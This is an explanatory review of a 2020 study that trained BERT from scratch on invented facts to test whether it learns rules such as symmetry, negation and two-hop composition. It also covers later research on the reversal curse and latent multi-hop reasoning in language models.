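# Kassner, Krojer and Schütze on whether language models reason symbolically over knowledge

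## The question and the experiment built to answer it

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict missing words. Given "Paris is the capital of" and a gap, most such models supply "France". The answer alone doesn't show how the model arrived at it. The training text may have contained that statement and the model memorized it, or the text may have contained a different statement that implies it, such as "France's capital is Paris", and the model inferred the answer.

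In *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) designed an experiment to separate reasoning from memorization. They trained models from scratch on invented facts, held back some facts that followed from the others, and then tested the models on the missing ones. The models did well on several rules that need a single premise but failed almost completely to combine two premises. They also tended to apply rules to relations where those rules do not hold.

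Kassner, Krojer and Schütze, all at LMU Munich, published the paper in November 2020 at the Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning. Kassner states in her doctoral dissertation, *Consistency and Completeness of Knowledge Acquired by Language Models* (2025), that she conceived the study, built the first proof of concept, ran the memorization experiments and wrote the first draft. Krojer, listed as an equal contributor in the paper, ran the reasoning experiments that followed the proof of concept. Schütze, Kassner's supervisor, discussed the work with her regularly and helped improve the draft.

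### Masked training and cloze queries

The model in the experiment was BERT, which Google researchers had introduced two years earlier. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, picked 15% of the word pieces in each passage at random, replaced most of them with a mask symbol, and trained the network to predict the originals from the text on both sides. A model trained this way is called a masked language model, whereas a next-token model such as GPT predicts each piece of text only from what precedes it. The original BERT was trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, about 3.3 billion words.

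BERT's masked training resembles the cloze test, a fill-in-the-gap exercise, so researchers can use the same format to test which facts BERT has learned, without training it further. In this literature, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). In a cloze query, a researcher writes the fact as a sentence, hides the object and checks which words the model ranks highest for the gap.

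### What earlier tests left open

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, used cloze queries to test whether a language model could replace a database of facts. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it filled in the right object. On facts from 41 Wikidata relations, the larger version of BERT ranked the right object first 32% of the time. A conventional system, which extracted facts from sentences known to express them and had generous help in matching names, scored 34%. On one-to-one relations such as "capital of", BERT reached 74.5%. But BERT had been trained on Wikipedia, which states many of these facts, and Petroni and colleagues warned that it might only have learned which subjects and objects occur together.

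Two of the three Munich authors, Kassner and Schütze, had already found some evidence for that worry. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019), they inserted "not" into the queries of Petroni and colleagues and found that the answers often stayed the same. BERT, for example, completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". They also put a misleading word, a "misprime", in front of the query. After "Talk?", BERT's first choice for "Birds can" became "talk". When the misprime was a wrong answer that the model already ranked fairly high, precision on questions BERT had got right fell by more than 60% for most sets of facts, and to almost nothing for birthplaces and birth dates. They concluded that models answer such queries by something closer to shallow pattern matching than to recall of learned facts and inference.

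The same paper contains a small forerunner of the 2020 experiment. Kassner and Schütze trained BERT from scratch on artificial sentences about 200 subjects, using 20 adjectives that formed ten pairs of opposites. For 70% of the subjects, the training text had both the positive and the negative sentences ("x is good", "x is not bad"); for the rest, it had only one kind. BERT completed about 90% of the training sentences correctly, but only about 20% of the withheld ones. After further training on sentences labelled true or false, it classified every withheld sentence correctly. BERT could therefore represent the distinction between positive and negative sentences, but it had not learned to do so from masked training on unlabelled sentences.

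Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019), in *oLMpics*, tested reasoning more directly, with eight tasks for pretrained models. One asked questions such as when the band John Lennon played in first formed, which takes two facts to answer. With three options to choose from, the pretrained models' best scores ranged from 46 to 53%, while a baseline in which only the word vectors were pretrained reached 54%. Careful controls separated what a model had learned in pretraining from what it learned during fine-tuning, the additional training on examples of the task, but did not separate inference from recall. The only check against the pretraining text compared how common each task's words were in it.

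Kassner and colleagues' main objection was that a correct answer might mean either that the model had inferred the fact or that it had seen the fact in training. The objection is stronger for some of the tasks than for others. A model may well have seen statements comparing the sizes of airplanes and houses. It is less likely to have seen the exact comparison of a 21-year-old with a 35-year-old, but that query supplies both numbers, so the answer depends little on stored facts. Testing more models does not remove the difficulty. *Life after BERT* (2022) repeated the tasks on a wider range of pretrained models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that none could solve the multi-hop comparison task without fine-tuning. If one had succeeded, it would still have been unclear whether it had inferred the answers or seen them in training.

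Another line of work avoided the problem by putting everything the model needed into its input. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, gave a model a short list of facts and rules in English and a statement to judge true or false. One list contained "Bob is big", "Big people are rough" and "All rough people are green", and the model had to judge "Bob is green". After training on many such puzzles, with new facts and rules each time, a relative of BERT called RoBERTa reached 99% accuracy. When trained on puzzles that needed at most three inference steps, it still scored 97.6% on puzzles that needed five. Clark and colleagues left open whether this was reasoning, and described the model as emulating a formal reasoner's inputs and outputs.

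Kassner and colleagues objected to this design because the model was given the premises along with the question. Much human inference relies on remembered facts instead. Someone who learned years ago that one country borders another can work out today that the second borders the first, without being told the premise again. To test a model for that ability, an experimenter must know everything in the training text and keep the premises out of the query. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of the field, contrasts Kassner and colleagues, who trained BERT from scratch on synthetic triples, with other studies that used BERT's published weights.

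### The six rules

The facts in the experiment involve entities, which can be subjects or objects, and attributes, which are properties and appear only as objects. In the formulas below, e, f and g stand for entities, a, b and c for attributes, and r, s and t for relations.

| Rule | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | (e, r, a) ⇔ (e, s, a) | (bird, can, fly) ⇔ (bird, is able to, fly) |
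| Symmetry | (e, r, f) ⇔ (f, r, e) | (Barack, married, Michelle) ⇔ (Michelle, married, Barack) |
| Inversion | (e, r, f) ⇔ (f, s, e) | (John, loves, soccer) ⇔ (soccer, thrills, John) |
| Negation | (e, r, a) ⇔ (e, not r, b), where b is the opposite of a | (Jupiter, is, big) ⇔ (Jupiter, is not, small) |
| Implication | (e, r, a) ⇒ (e, s, b), (e, s, c), … | (dog, is, mammal) ⇒ (dog, has, hair), (dog, has, neocortex) |
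| Composition | (e, r, f) ∧ (f, s, g) ⇒ (e, t, g) | (leopard, faster than, sheep) ∧ (sheep, faster than, snail) ⇒ (leopard, faster than, snail) |

Composition is the only two-hop rule, because its conclusion follows from two facts that share an entity, here the sheep. The other five rules are one-hop, with a single fact as premise.

Two of the examples are a little more intuitive than the rules they illustrate. In ordinary English a thing can be neither big nor small, so "not small" does not entail "big". The negation corpus stipulates that it does, and tests whether the model can swap an attribute for its partner while adding or removing "not". The composition example uses one relation throughout, so it is a case of transitivity. In the corpus, the generating program draws r, s and t separately, so the model has to learn from instances alone that this r followed by this s yields this t.

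### From sampling to test query

Kassner and colleagues built a separate corpus for each rule from a vocabulary of 5,000 entities, 500 relations and 1,000 attributes, all of them artificial strings. Half of the relations followed the rule, and the other half appeared in random facts that followed no rule. The strings had no use outside the corpus and the model had no earlier training, so anything it associated with a string had to come from these facts.

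One instance of symmetry, with made-up labels, goes as follows.

1. The program draws a relation that is to be symmetric, say r17, and two entities, say e14 and e302.
2. It writes the fact (e14, r17, e302) into a set C, which holds premises, and the reversed fact (e302, r17, e14) into a set D, which holds conclusions.
3. It repeats the draw of entities until r17 has 800 such pairs, and then turns to the next relation.
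4. All of C goes into the training corpus, together with a random 90% of D. The remaining 10% of D becomes the test set. Suppose that (e302, r17, e14) lands there.
5. BERT trains on the corpus, with each fact as a separate example. It meets "e14 r17 e302", and for about 720 of the 800 pairs under r17 it meets both directions.
6. At test time BERT receives "e302 r17" followed by a mask. The right answer is e14.

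Only what the model learned in training can point it to e14. The held-out fact could have entered training by accident if the program happened to draw the same two entities in the opposite order, but with 25 million possible ordered pairs, the odds for any one fact are about three in 100,000. Recall of the same fact is therefore a very unlikely explanation for a correct answer. The model could still answer correctly without grasping symmetry in the logician's sense, since a model that ignored word order would give the same answer.

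The other corpora follow the same plan with different templates. For negation, a coin toss determines which member of the pair contains the "not" and serves as the premise. For implication, the program links one attribute to four others and applies the pattern to many entities. In the example in the paper's appendix, everyone who has flu has a cough, a runny nose, a headache and a fever. If Kevin's fever is in the test set, the model can use the facts that Kevin has flu and that many other patients have both flu and fever.

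The paper does not make clear how many relations obeyed the rule in each corpus. In discussing symmetry, Kassner and colleagues write that 250 of the 500 relations were symmetric, but their pseudocode samples relations 20 times, and in the appendix they refer to "the presented 20 rules". At 800 pairs per relation, 250 relations would give 200,000 pairs and 20,000 held-out facts, while 20 relations would give 16,000 and 1,600. The figures would be consistent if the program drew 20 relations from a pool of 250, but Kassner and colleagues do not reconcile them. The discrepancy may matter little for the scores, since the researchers report in the appendix that earlier runs with 50 or 100 rules showed the same trends and similar numbers.

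The score is precision at m, where m is the number of correct objects for a query. For each query, the experimenters take the model's m highest-ranked predictions and compute the share that are correct, then average over all queries. If there is one correct object, the score depends on whether the model ranks it first. Kevin has four symptoms, so a model with three of them in its top four scores 75%. It is unclear from the description whether m includes correct objects that were already in the training corpus. If it does, a model that had only stored Kevin's cough, runny nose and headache could score 75% without inferring the fever. Petroni and colleagues had guarded against a related problem by removing the other valid objects before ranking.

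Kassner and colleagues started from BERT-base, the smaller of the two original sizes, with 12 layers. For negation and composition, where test scores were low, they tried every depth from one layer to twelve and reported the best result. They describe no separate validation set, so picking the best result may have inflated the two scores slightly, but it cannot explain why they were low.

### The limits the authors set out

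Kassner and colleagues name the artificiality of their data as one limitation. Natural text is noisier, its entities often run to several words, and its relations can link more than two things. They also gave each corpus only one rule. This kept other rules from competing with the one under test, but it also left out the groupings, hierarchies and varied contexts that surround facts in ordinary text and might help a model learn. Adding groups of similar entities did make composition partly learnable.

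The study's small scale is the main limit on applying its results to later models. The experiments used BERT-base and smaller versions of it, trained on corpora orders of magnitude smaller than those of ordinary pretraining, and the team varied model and corpus size only as far as available computing power allowed. If a small network can learn a rule from bare triples, then masked training can in principle produce that kind of inference, but where a small network fails, a larger one or more data might still succeed. Kassner makes a similar reservation about her whole dissertation, which mostly studies early models, and leaves to future work how the findings transfer to larger ones.

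## Rules with one premise: equivalence, implication, symmetry, inversion and negation

BERT filled in most of the held-out facts correctly for four of the five one-hop rules. Its precision on the training facts was at least 99.95% for every rule, so it had stored the premises. The differences in the table come from how well it inferred the held-out facts from those premises.

| Rule | Precision on held-out facts | Authors' verdict |
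|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | 98.40% | Not learned correctly |
| Equivalence | 98.28% | Learned |
| Inversion | 87.21% | Not learned correctly |
| Implication | 80.53% | Learned |
| Negation | 20.54% | Not learned correctly |

Kassner and colleagues concluded that the models had learned implication, with a score of about 80%, but had not learned symmetry correctly, despite a score above 98%. Held-out facts only test whether a model applies a rule where it holds, so a model that applies the rule everywhere will also pass. The researchers therefore tested symmetry and inversion for overgeneralization, which means applying a rule to relations that do not obey it, and ran a related check on negation. They did no follow-up on equivalence or implication.

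### Equivalence and implication

In the equivalence corpus, two equivalent relations always share their attributes, so whatever "can" fly also "is able to" fly. BERT must have linked the two relations in some way to reach 98%. Each entity appears in several facts with different attributes, so a model that ignored the relation and only associated a bird with flying would often pick the wrong attribute. BERT may also have transferred attributes between unrelated relations, which the test would not have revealed.

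Implication is harder to judge because of how the program split the corpus. In the flu example, every patient's flu goes into training, but the program picks conclusions for the test set individually rather than by patient. Kevin's fever can therefore be in the test set while his cough, runny nose and headache stay in training. Each of those three has a 90% chance of staying. The chance that all three are missing is 0.1³, so 99.9% of held-out conclusions have at least one other conclusion about the same patient in training, and 73% have all three.

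This gives the model a second way to reach the answer. The test query is "Kevin HasSymptom" followed by a mask. The training data completes the same words with "cough", "runny nose" and "headache", and includes hundreds of other patients who had those symptoms together with a fever. BERT could therefore predict "fever" from the other three symptoms without using the fact that Kevin has flu. That would still be an inference from stored facts, but it would work equally well in a corpus that never mentioned flu. This is a reading of the published pseudocode, not an experimental finding. An experimenter could distinguish the two routes by withholding all four symptoms for some patients and leaving only the flu.

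### Negation

The score of 20.54% for negation came from a four-layer model. Kassner and colleagues attribute the gap between negation and implication to differences in repetition. Hundreds of entities share each implication, whereas in the negation corpus BERT had to learn the opposite of each of 1,000 attributes. With 800 instances per relation, each attribute served as a premise less than once per relation on average. Precision rose when the researchers reduced the number of attributes, reaching 91% with 125 attributes, each used about six times per relation. They note that using so few attributes makes negation very similar to implication.

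In a separate experiment, Kassner, Krojer and Schütze added attributes that had no opposite and put them into random facts, some with "not" and some without. After training, they inserted or removed the "not" and tested BERT again. In 38% of cases BERT contradicted itself by giving the same attribute with and without "not", though it still handled attributes that had opposites. They concluded that BERT had learned from co-occurrence which attribute replaces which when "not" appears, and had no general concept of negation. The corpus offered little from which to learn one, since nothing in it showed that a fact and its negation exclude each other. Still, the result agrees with the earlier finding that BERT completed "Birds cannot" with "fly".

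Much larger models still make this kind of error. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". When a model answered the plain question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated question 37 to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5, the two commercial models. On the part of the test closest to recall of stored facts, their rates were 45% and 34%. The open models that Yoon and colleagues could examine more closely repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident of it.

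Inside these open models, the researchers found that "not" weakens retrieval of the original answer and promotes a stock alternative of the same type, such as Paris when the answer is a capital. The models fail when the weakening is too slight or when the stock alternative is the answer to be avoided. Such questions are unusual, so they may be harder than everyday negation. But the failure resembles the one in the 2020 experiment, because "not" changes how likely the model is to give each answer without ruling out the original one.

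### Symmetry applied to every relation

A model that ignored word order would pass the symmetry test as well as one that had learned the rule. If it stored "e14 r17 e302" as an unordered set of strings, it would complete "e302 r17" with the missing string, e14. Telling the two models apart requires a relation that is not symmetric. Suppose that r400 is one of the random relations and that the training corpus contains "e51 r400 e77". The model that ignores word order would wrongly complete "e77 r400" with e51, which is like concluding that Ben is Anna's mother because Anna is Ben's.

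When Kassner and colleagues ran this check, BERT returned the original subject in close to 100% of cases, which means it treated all relations as symmetric. The researchers thought the setup was unfair because the training data contained no evidence against symmetry, so they built another corpus that included some. They added as many new relations as there were old ones and wrote their facts as chains, (e, r, f) and (f, r, g), with g different from e. In each chain, f is both a subject and an object of the same relation, but no fact also appears in reverse. BERT memorized the chains perfectly, but on the test set it treated only 14.85% of these facts as non-symmetric and the rest as symmetric.

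BERT's perfect memorization rules out the simplest explanation, that it could not use word order. If it ignored order, both e and g would fit the query "f r", and it could not reliably choose g. BERT chose g when it had seen that fact in training. It tends to reverse facts on queries for which it has no stored answer. The added chains were also weak evidence, because they never contradict symmetry: if Ben has Carla as a friend, he may have Anna as well. BERT could have learned only from the absence of reversed facts that these relations are not symmetric.

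### Inversion

BERT applied inversion correctly in most cases, but Kassner and colleagues found that it could also make wrong inferences from the same premise. This is like correctly inferring "France has capital Paris" from "Paris is the capital of France", but also inferring "Paris has capital France" and "France is the capital of Paris". The paper does not report how often BERT made these errors.

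They added counter-evidence here too, putting two more facts with new objects, (f, r, g) and (e, s, h), into the corpus for each pair (f, r, e) and (e, s, f). Precision on the held-out inversions fell from 87.21% to 17%. This fall is hard to interpret because BERT is tested on completing "e s" with f, and the added fact gives that same query another answer, h, which BERT could memorize. If the scoring counted h as an error, a model that had learned the inversion perfectly could still fail. The researchers do not explain how they treated such answers and conclude only that rule learning is complicated to evaluate.

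### Why people might not make the same mistake

Kassner and colleagues contrast BERT with human learners. Almost all classes of English verbs are asymmetric. For example, if the cat chases the mouse, it does not follow that the mouse chases the cat. People therefore probably assume that a new relation runs one way until they see evidence that it runs both ways. BERT showed no such bias, and the researchers warn that this would be a problem for models that learn from natural text. They add that the result might be different with a far bigger corpus in which every relation appeared millions of times.

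Another reason for caution is that, by the paper's account, half of the relations in the symmetry corpus were symmetric, a far higher share than in English. This gave a model trained only on that corpus some evidence that a relation would also hold in reverse. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) argues that in natural text, even sentences of the form "A is the same as B" rarely keep their meaning when reversed. Calling a mental illness the same as a physical illness makes a different point from calling a physical illness the same as a mental one. If so, training on ordinary text gives a model evidence against reversing statements.

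Yuan and Vlachos (2025), in *Capturing Symmetry and Antisymmetry in Language Models through Symmetry-Aware Training Objectives*, tested whether RoBERTa can tell symmetric relations from antisymmetric ones, using 14 relations from Wikidata. They gave it a sentence such as "Country A borders country B" together with its reversal, and asked whether the second followed from the first or contradicted it. The large version of RoBERTa scored 48 to 50%, no better than guessing. After retraining on as few as 48 examples, it scored 100%. The distinction is therefore easy to teach with explicit labels, at least when the premise is in the input and the name of the relation settles the answer. The work dates from December 2023 and used older models. A more recent comparison of word relations, *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026), also found that ModernBERT, LLaDA and LLaMA represent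 direction poorly, with scores close to chance.

### The reversal curse

BERT reversed facts too much, but next-token models often fail to reverse them. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2023), which found that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to answer when given B and asked for A. One of their invented facts was that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". A model that has learned to continue her name with the film may be unable to name her when given the film. Strong models can often reverse a fact that is in the prompt, so the failure concerns knowledge stored in the weights.

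The training objective accounts for much of the difference. A next-token model that reads the sentence is trained to predict the film from the name, but not the reverse. A masked model sometimes has the name hidden and must recover it from the film. This also affects how to interpret the 98.40% for symmetry. When BERT trained on "e14 r17 e302", it sometimes had to predict e14 from r17 and e302. The test query contains the same two strings and has the same answer, with only the position of the gap changed.

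Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2025), in *RECALL*, ran an experiment similar to the one on the inversion corpus, but with a next-token model instead of BERT. They trained an eight-layer model on a full set of forward facts and the inverses of half of them, then tested it on the remaining inverses. It scored 0, compared with BERT's 87.21%. The designs also differ in other ways, including that BERT saw 90% of the inverses, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

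Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested whether predicting the subject matters for reversal. They invented 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse, and trained small models from scratch. For 200 facts, the models saw only the forward direction. A masked model then answered all the reverse queries correctly, while a next-token model failed. When they changed the masking so that the model never had to predict the subject of a forward fact, reversal accuracy fell to 0%. The same happened with pretrained models on two other datasets. Seeing a word in training is evidently not enough for a model to learn to produce it. In a further test, a model that always saw the object but never had to predict it could not complete even the forward fact.

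Coda-Forno and colleagues also tested whether a successful model stores one fact that it can read in either direction. They compared its internal states when it answered the forward and reverse queries. In the masked model, the two states were about as far apart as those for unrelated facts. A linear classifier also confused the step from a fact to its reverse with the step to another fact about the same subject. They conclude that the model probably stores the two directions as separate entries, though a non-linear link between them remains possible. If BERT did the same in 2020, its correct answers came from a second entry stored during training, and it needed to infer less than its scores suggest.

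Masking alone does not explain why practice with a gap at the start of a sentence helps with a gap at the end. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, offer an explanation for masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masks step by step. In a one-layer model, a visible word B adds α × Y to the score of a candidate A for the gap, where Y is how strongly B supports A and α is the attention weight from the gap to B. Training on the forward sentence raises Y. If the model encodes position only in its attention, Y is the same wherever B stands, so it can also raise A's score in the reverse query.

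BERT's original design mixes position into the word representations, and Jeon and colleagues' model transferred poorly to reverse queries with this method. After forward-only training on sequences of ten symbols, it reached 11.5% on reverse queries, compared with 43.1% and 99.8% for two methods that keep position in the attention. Kassner and colleagues' BERT still reversed almost everything, likely because its corpus contained both directions for the symmetric relations, so it had practice with the answer in either place.

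In this account, Y depends on the two entities and not on whether the relation permits reversal. The same mechanism could therefore produce both valid inferences and BERT's false ones, and Jeon and colleagues leave harmful "over-reversal" as an open question. Masked training also doesn't guarantee success. *DiffER* (2026) reports a masked diffusion model whose performance collapsed on direct reversal, and attributes this partly to names that the model splits into several pieces and to training data that runs mostly in one direction.

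Coda-Forno and colleagues did test for overgeneralization. They trained a masked model on "A > B", then asked it to fill the gap after "B >". It never answered A, so masked training does not always lead to overgeneralization. However, their corpus made overgeneralization easier to avoid. It contained no symmetric relations, and it appears to give every entity its own fact under every relation, so the model would already have a memorized answer for "B >". BERT also respected direction when it had a memorized answer. The model passed on a second dataset too, with sentences such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", but for that dataset they used a pretrained BERT that had already read many English comparisons.

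Next-token models can learn symmetry and inversion if the query keeps the order of the training text. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, trained GPT-style models from scratch on short texts about invented people. For some people, the texts contained "A is the father of B" but not "B is the son of A". The models answered "Who is the son of A?" with B in more than 95% of cases under the best conditions. This requires some knowledge of how "father" relates to "son", but B still comes after A, as it did in training. Accuracy was far lower when the query gave B and asked for A, for both symmetric and inverse relations. Zhu and colleagues infer that word order causes the reversal curse, not a failure to learn what the relations mean.

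In Zhu and colleagues' study, when the premise was in the prompt and the people were new to the model, accuracy jumped from near zero to above 95% once the training text covered enough groups of people. When the model had to rely on a stored premise, accuracy instead fell as the text grew, to below 5% at 200,000 groups. They attribute the fall to the model's limited room for so many names, because deeper models did better. They did not test for overgeneralization, such as whether a model that had read "A is the father of B" would also name B as A's brother. They also list antisymmetric relations among what they left untested.

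Scale and newer training methods have not removed the reversal curse. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5, a reasoning-oriented next-token model with 4 billion parameters, on facts in one direction. It correctly answered 81 to 100% of queries in that direction and 0 to 3% in reverse. But in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) dispute that the failure is a fundamental limit of next-token models. They added statements like "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data, which contain no information about whom Alice married. A model with 1 billion parameters then correctly answered about half of the reverse questions, up from almost none. The result fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding about prediction, since the added sentences require the model to produce "Alice".

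## Composition: combining two remembered facts

Composition, the only two-hop rule, was the clearest failure in the 2020 study. BERT completed 99.98% of the training facts correctly but only 0.01% of the held-out conclusions. Kassner and colleagues tried twelve model depths, and none improved the result. The score also stayed flat throughout training, which they took as evidence that the model did not simply need more training.

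### Why remembered premises are harder to combine

Suppose the corpus contains (e14, r3, e302) and (e302, r8, e77), and r3 followed by r8 always yields r21. The test query is "e14 r21" followed by a mask. BERT has to recall e302, the bridge entity connecting the two facts, from e14 and r3, and then recall e77 from e302 and r8. The query does not contain e302, r3 or r8, so BERT must also have learned from about 720 training examples that r21 stands for r3 followed by r8. Most later studies make this part easier by naming both relations, as in "When was Y's closest friend born?"

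If the two premises are in the prompt, the model does not have to retrieve either from its weights. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) suggest in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that this makes composition easier because attention, the mechanism that relates the words of an input to each other, can reach both facts at once. Facts stored in the weights have to be retrieved in order, because a standard transformer passes its input through its layers once, and the layers that supply the second fact must come after those that supply the bridge entity.

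Balesni and colleagues tried to enforce this order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts into its early layers and the second facts into later ones. The model still could not combine them. The researchers suspect the problem is how the network represents the bridge entity. Learning the first fact trains the network to produce e302 as an output, while learning the second trains it to use e302 as an input, and a representation that suits one role may not suit the other.

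Models can also fail when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests on a puzzle of seven short sentences. The models had up to 8 billion parameters and were trained on up to a trillion tokens (pieces of text). Three sentences gave people's birth years, three said that someone else was born in the same year as one of those people, and the last asked for a birth year. The largest transformers scored about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

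### The enriched corpus

Kassner and colleagues then tested whether more structure in the data would help. They divided the entities into groups of ten and defined relations between whole groups, making the members of a group interchangeable. In their example, planes are faster than cars and cars are faster than bikes, so planes are faster than bikes. With ten of each, the corpus has 100 facts about planes and cars, 100 about cars and bikes, and 100 conclusions about planes and bikes. The training set includes all the premises and about 90 of the conclusions. Another relation, "samegroup", links the members of each group.

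On this corpus, precision on held-out conclusions rose well above 50% and peaked at 76%. The researchers concluded that two-hop rules are difficult for BERT but learnable when entities and relations belong to a rich semantic structure.

Another possible explanation is that BERT inferred the held-out conclusions from similar facts in the training data. Suppose the held-out conclusion is that plane 1 is faster than bike 1. On average, training still includes about eight of the nine facts comparing plane 1 with the other bikes, and about eight of the nine comparing the other planes with bike 1. The "samegroup" facts also show that the ten bikes belong together. BERT could predict the conclusion from these facts without using anything it had learned about cars. In the implication corpus, it could similarly have predicted a patient's missing symptom from their other symptoms.

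This is an interpretation of the design, and the paper reports no experiment that tests it. The simplest test would be to remove the premises and train again. If precision stayed near 76% without any facts about cars, BERT would not have needed composition to reach it. The original corpus had no such shortcut, because each pair of premises led to a single conclusion and the entities had no groups. But the groups also made real composition easier, since any of the ten cars could link a plane to a bike. The higher score could reflect better composition, the shortcut or both.

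Plain recall is a less likely explanation. If the score counted all ten bikes as correct answers for plane 1, a model that had only memorized the training facts could exceed 80%. But the result on the original corpus suggests that the researchers did not count answers already in the training data. If that corpus followed the published sampling procedure, about 13% of its held-out queries also had a correct answer in the training data. Counting those answers would have raised the score to several percent, but it was 0.01%. If the scoring was the same for both corpora, BERT filled in conclusions it had not seen.

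### When composition extends to new facts

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, compared two conditions that had also differed in other ways in the 2020 corpora. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For half of the people, the training text could also include composed statements, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford", while for the other half it contained only the separate facts. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on two-hop questions about three quarters of the first group and tested them on everyone else.

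In the best of nine training mixtures, accuracy on two-hop questions reached 76% for the remaining people in the first group. For the second group, whom the models had never seen in a composed statement, it stayed at 1% to 2% in every mixture. Missing knowledge does not explain the gap, because the model trained on the best mixture correctly answered 82% of one-hop questions about the second group.

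The 0.76 may overstate how much the model inferred. Karmim and colleagues withheld the two-hop questions about these people from fine-tuning, but the earlier training apparently included the corresponding composed statements, so the model may have recalled some of the correct answers. When the composed statements always named the friend, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford", accuracy was only 0.02. That would make sense if the model depended on having seen wording close to the question, which doesn't name the friend. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations specific to particular people rather than a reusable way of composing facts.

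The original 2020 corpus resembles the condition in which composition failed. Each held-out conclusion was normally the only one its two premises supported, so BERT had never seen those premises combined. The match is imperfect because the same entities could appear in other conclusions. The enriched corpus resembles the condition with composed examples, since each premise supported ten conclusions and about nine of them were in training. The results follow the same pattern, with almost no correct answers on the original corpus and about three quarters correct on the enriched one.

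*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), narrows the problem to the second fact. They trained an eight-layer next-token model on many single facts but used only some of them in composed examples. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if their second fact had been the second step of a composed example in training, even when the first fact had never appeared in one. It failed when the second fact had never been used as a second step.

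Zhang and colleagues explain this by what different layers learn. In a two-hop question, the lower layers identify the bridge entity, and the upper layers must use it to look up the second fact. But when the model learns the second fact in isolation, the lower layers already retrieve the answer, so the upper layers learn only to turn it into output and not to do the lookup. Running the input twice through the same layers, a design called a looped transformer, largely solved the problem because the second pass could use the lookup learned for single facts.

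Changing the training data can also work. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, put a filler symbol in front of single facts so that each fact also appeared in the position it would occupy as the second step of a question. A standard transformer then learned to combine facts it had never seen combined, and its accuracy rose from near zero to perfect. It still needed training examples that combined other facts, and those facts also had to appear in the new format. The failure was therefore not a fixed limit of the architecture, at least in this artificial world of 200 entities.

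These results suggest two further reasons why BERT may have failed in 2020. First, it may have seen too few composed examples. Venuto and Venuto used 12.6 for each single fact in their main experiments, whereas both 2020 corpora had about 0.45 for each premise. Since the ratio was the same in both, it cannot explain why the enriched corpus did better. Second, BERT may not have been trained for long enough. In both of the 2026 studies, the models did not begin to generalize until well after they had fitted their training examples, so a flat learning curve is weaker evidence against undertraining than it seemed in 2020.

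It is unclear how far these remedies apply to ordinary language models. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) point out that controlled studies usually train the model to predict only the answer, while language models learn to predict every token. They built looped models that pass the bridge entity to the second pass in the same form as an input word. With answer-only training, two of their three designs answered almost all questions whose bridge entity had appeared in no composed example. With ordinary next-token training, the best design's accuracy peaked at 78% on average, then fell even though the model could still recall both facts.

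### Latent reasoning in large models

Latent reasoning is inference without written intermediate steps. Kassner later studied it with Sohee Yang and others in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024). They found that signs of the first step became stronger in larger models, while the second step barely improved.

It is hard to tell whether such models reach a correct answer by combining facts, the same difficulty that led Kassner, Krojer and Schütze to use invented facts. One test question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" because her name often appears near those words, without working out the year. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, therefore kept only questions whose subject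 and answer never appeared together in a collection of 4.8 billion documents. They also discarded answers that a model could guess from part of the question.

When GPT-4o knew both facts, it combined them in 7.6% of cases without written steps and 92.8% with them. In a comparison set without safeguards against shortcuts, models' average scores for latent reasoning were about three times as high, so shortcuts can account for much of the apparent ability.

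GPT-4o succeeded in 84.5% of cases when the bridge entity was a country, but in only 5.7% when it was a year. Questions with years made up 96% of the dataset, so they largely determined the overall figure. Yang and colleagues speculate that facts about countries appear together, or already combined, more often in training data. This would fit the controlled studies, where practice at combining particular facts had a large effect.

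The researchers could check the complete training data for one smaller model, OLMo 7B. It correctly answered 13 of the 110 two-hop questions for which it knew both facts at some point. In 12 of these cases, it learned the separate facts before it began to answer the combined question, although the subject and answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. Latent composition can therefore emerge from ordinary text, but it was rare in this model.

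Written reasoning makes the task easier because the model has to recall only one fact at each step. It first writes down the bridge entity, which then becomes part of its input. Current models solve research-level mathematics problems using written reasoning, so a failure at latent composition is weak evidence of what a model can work out when it writes down its steps.

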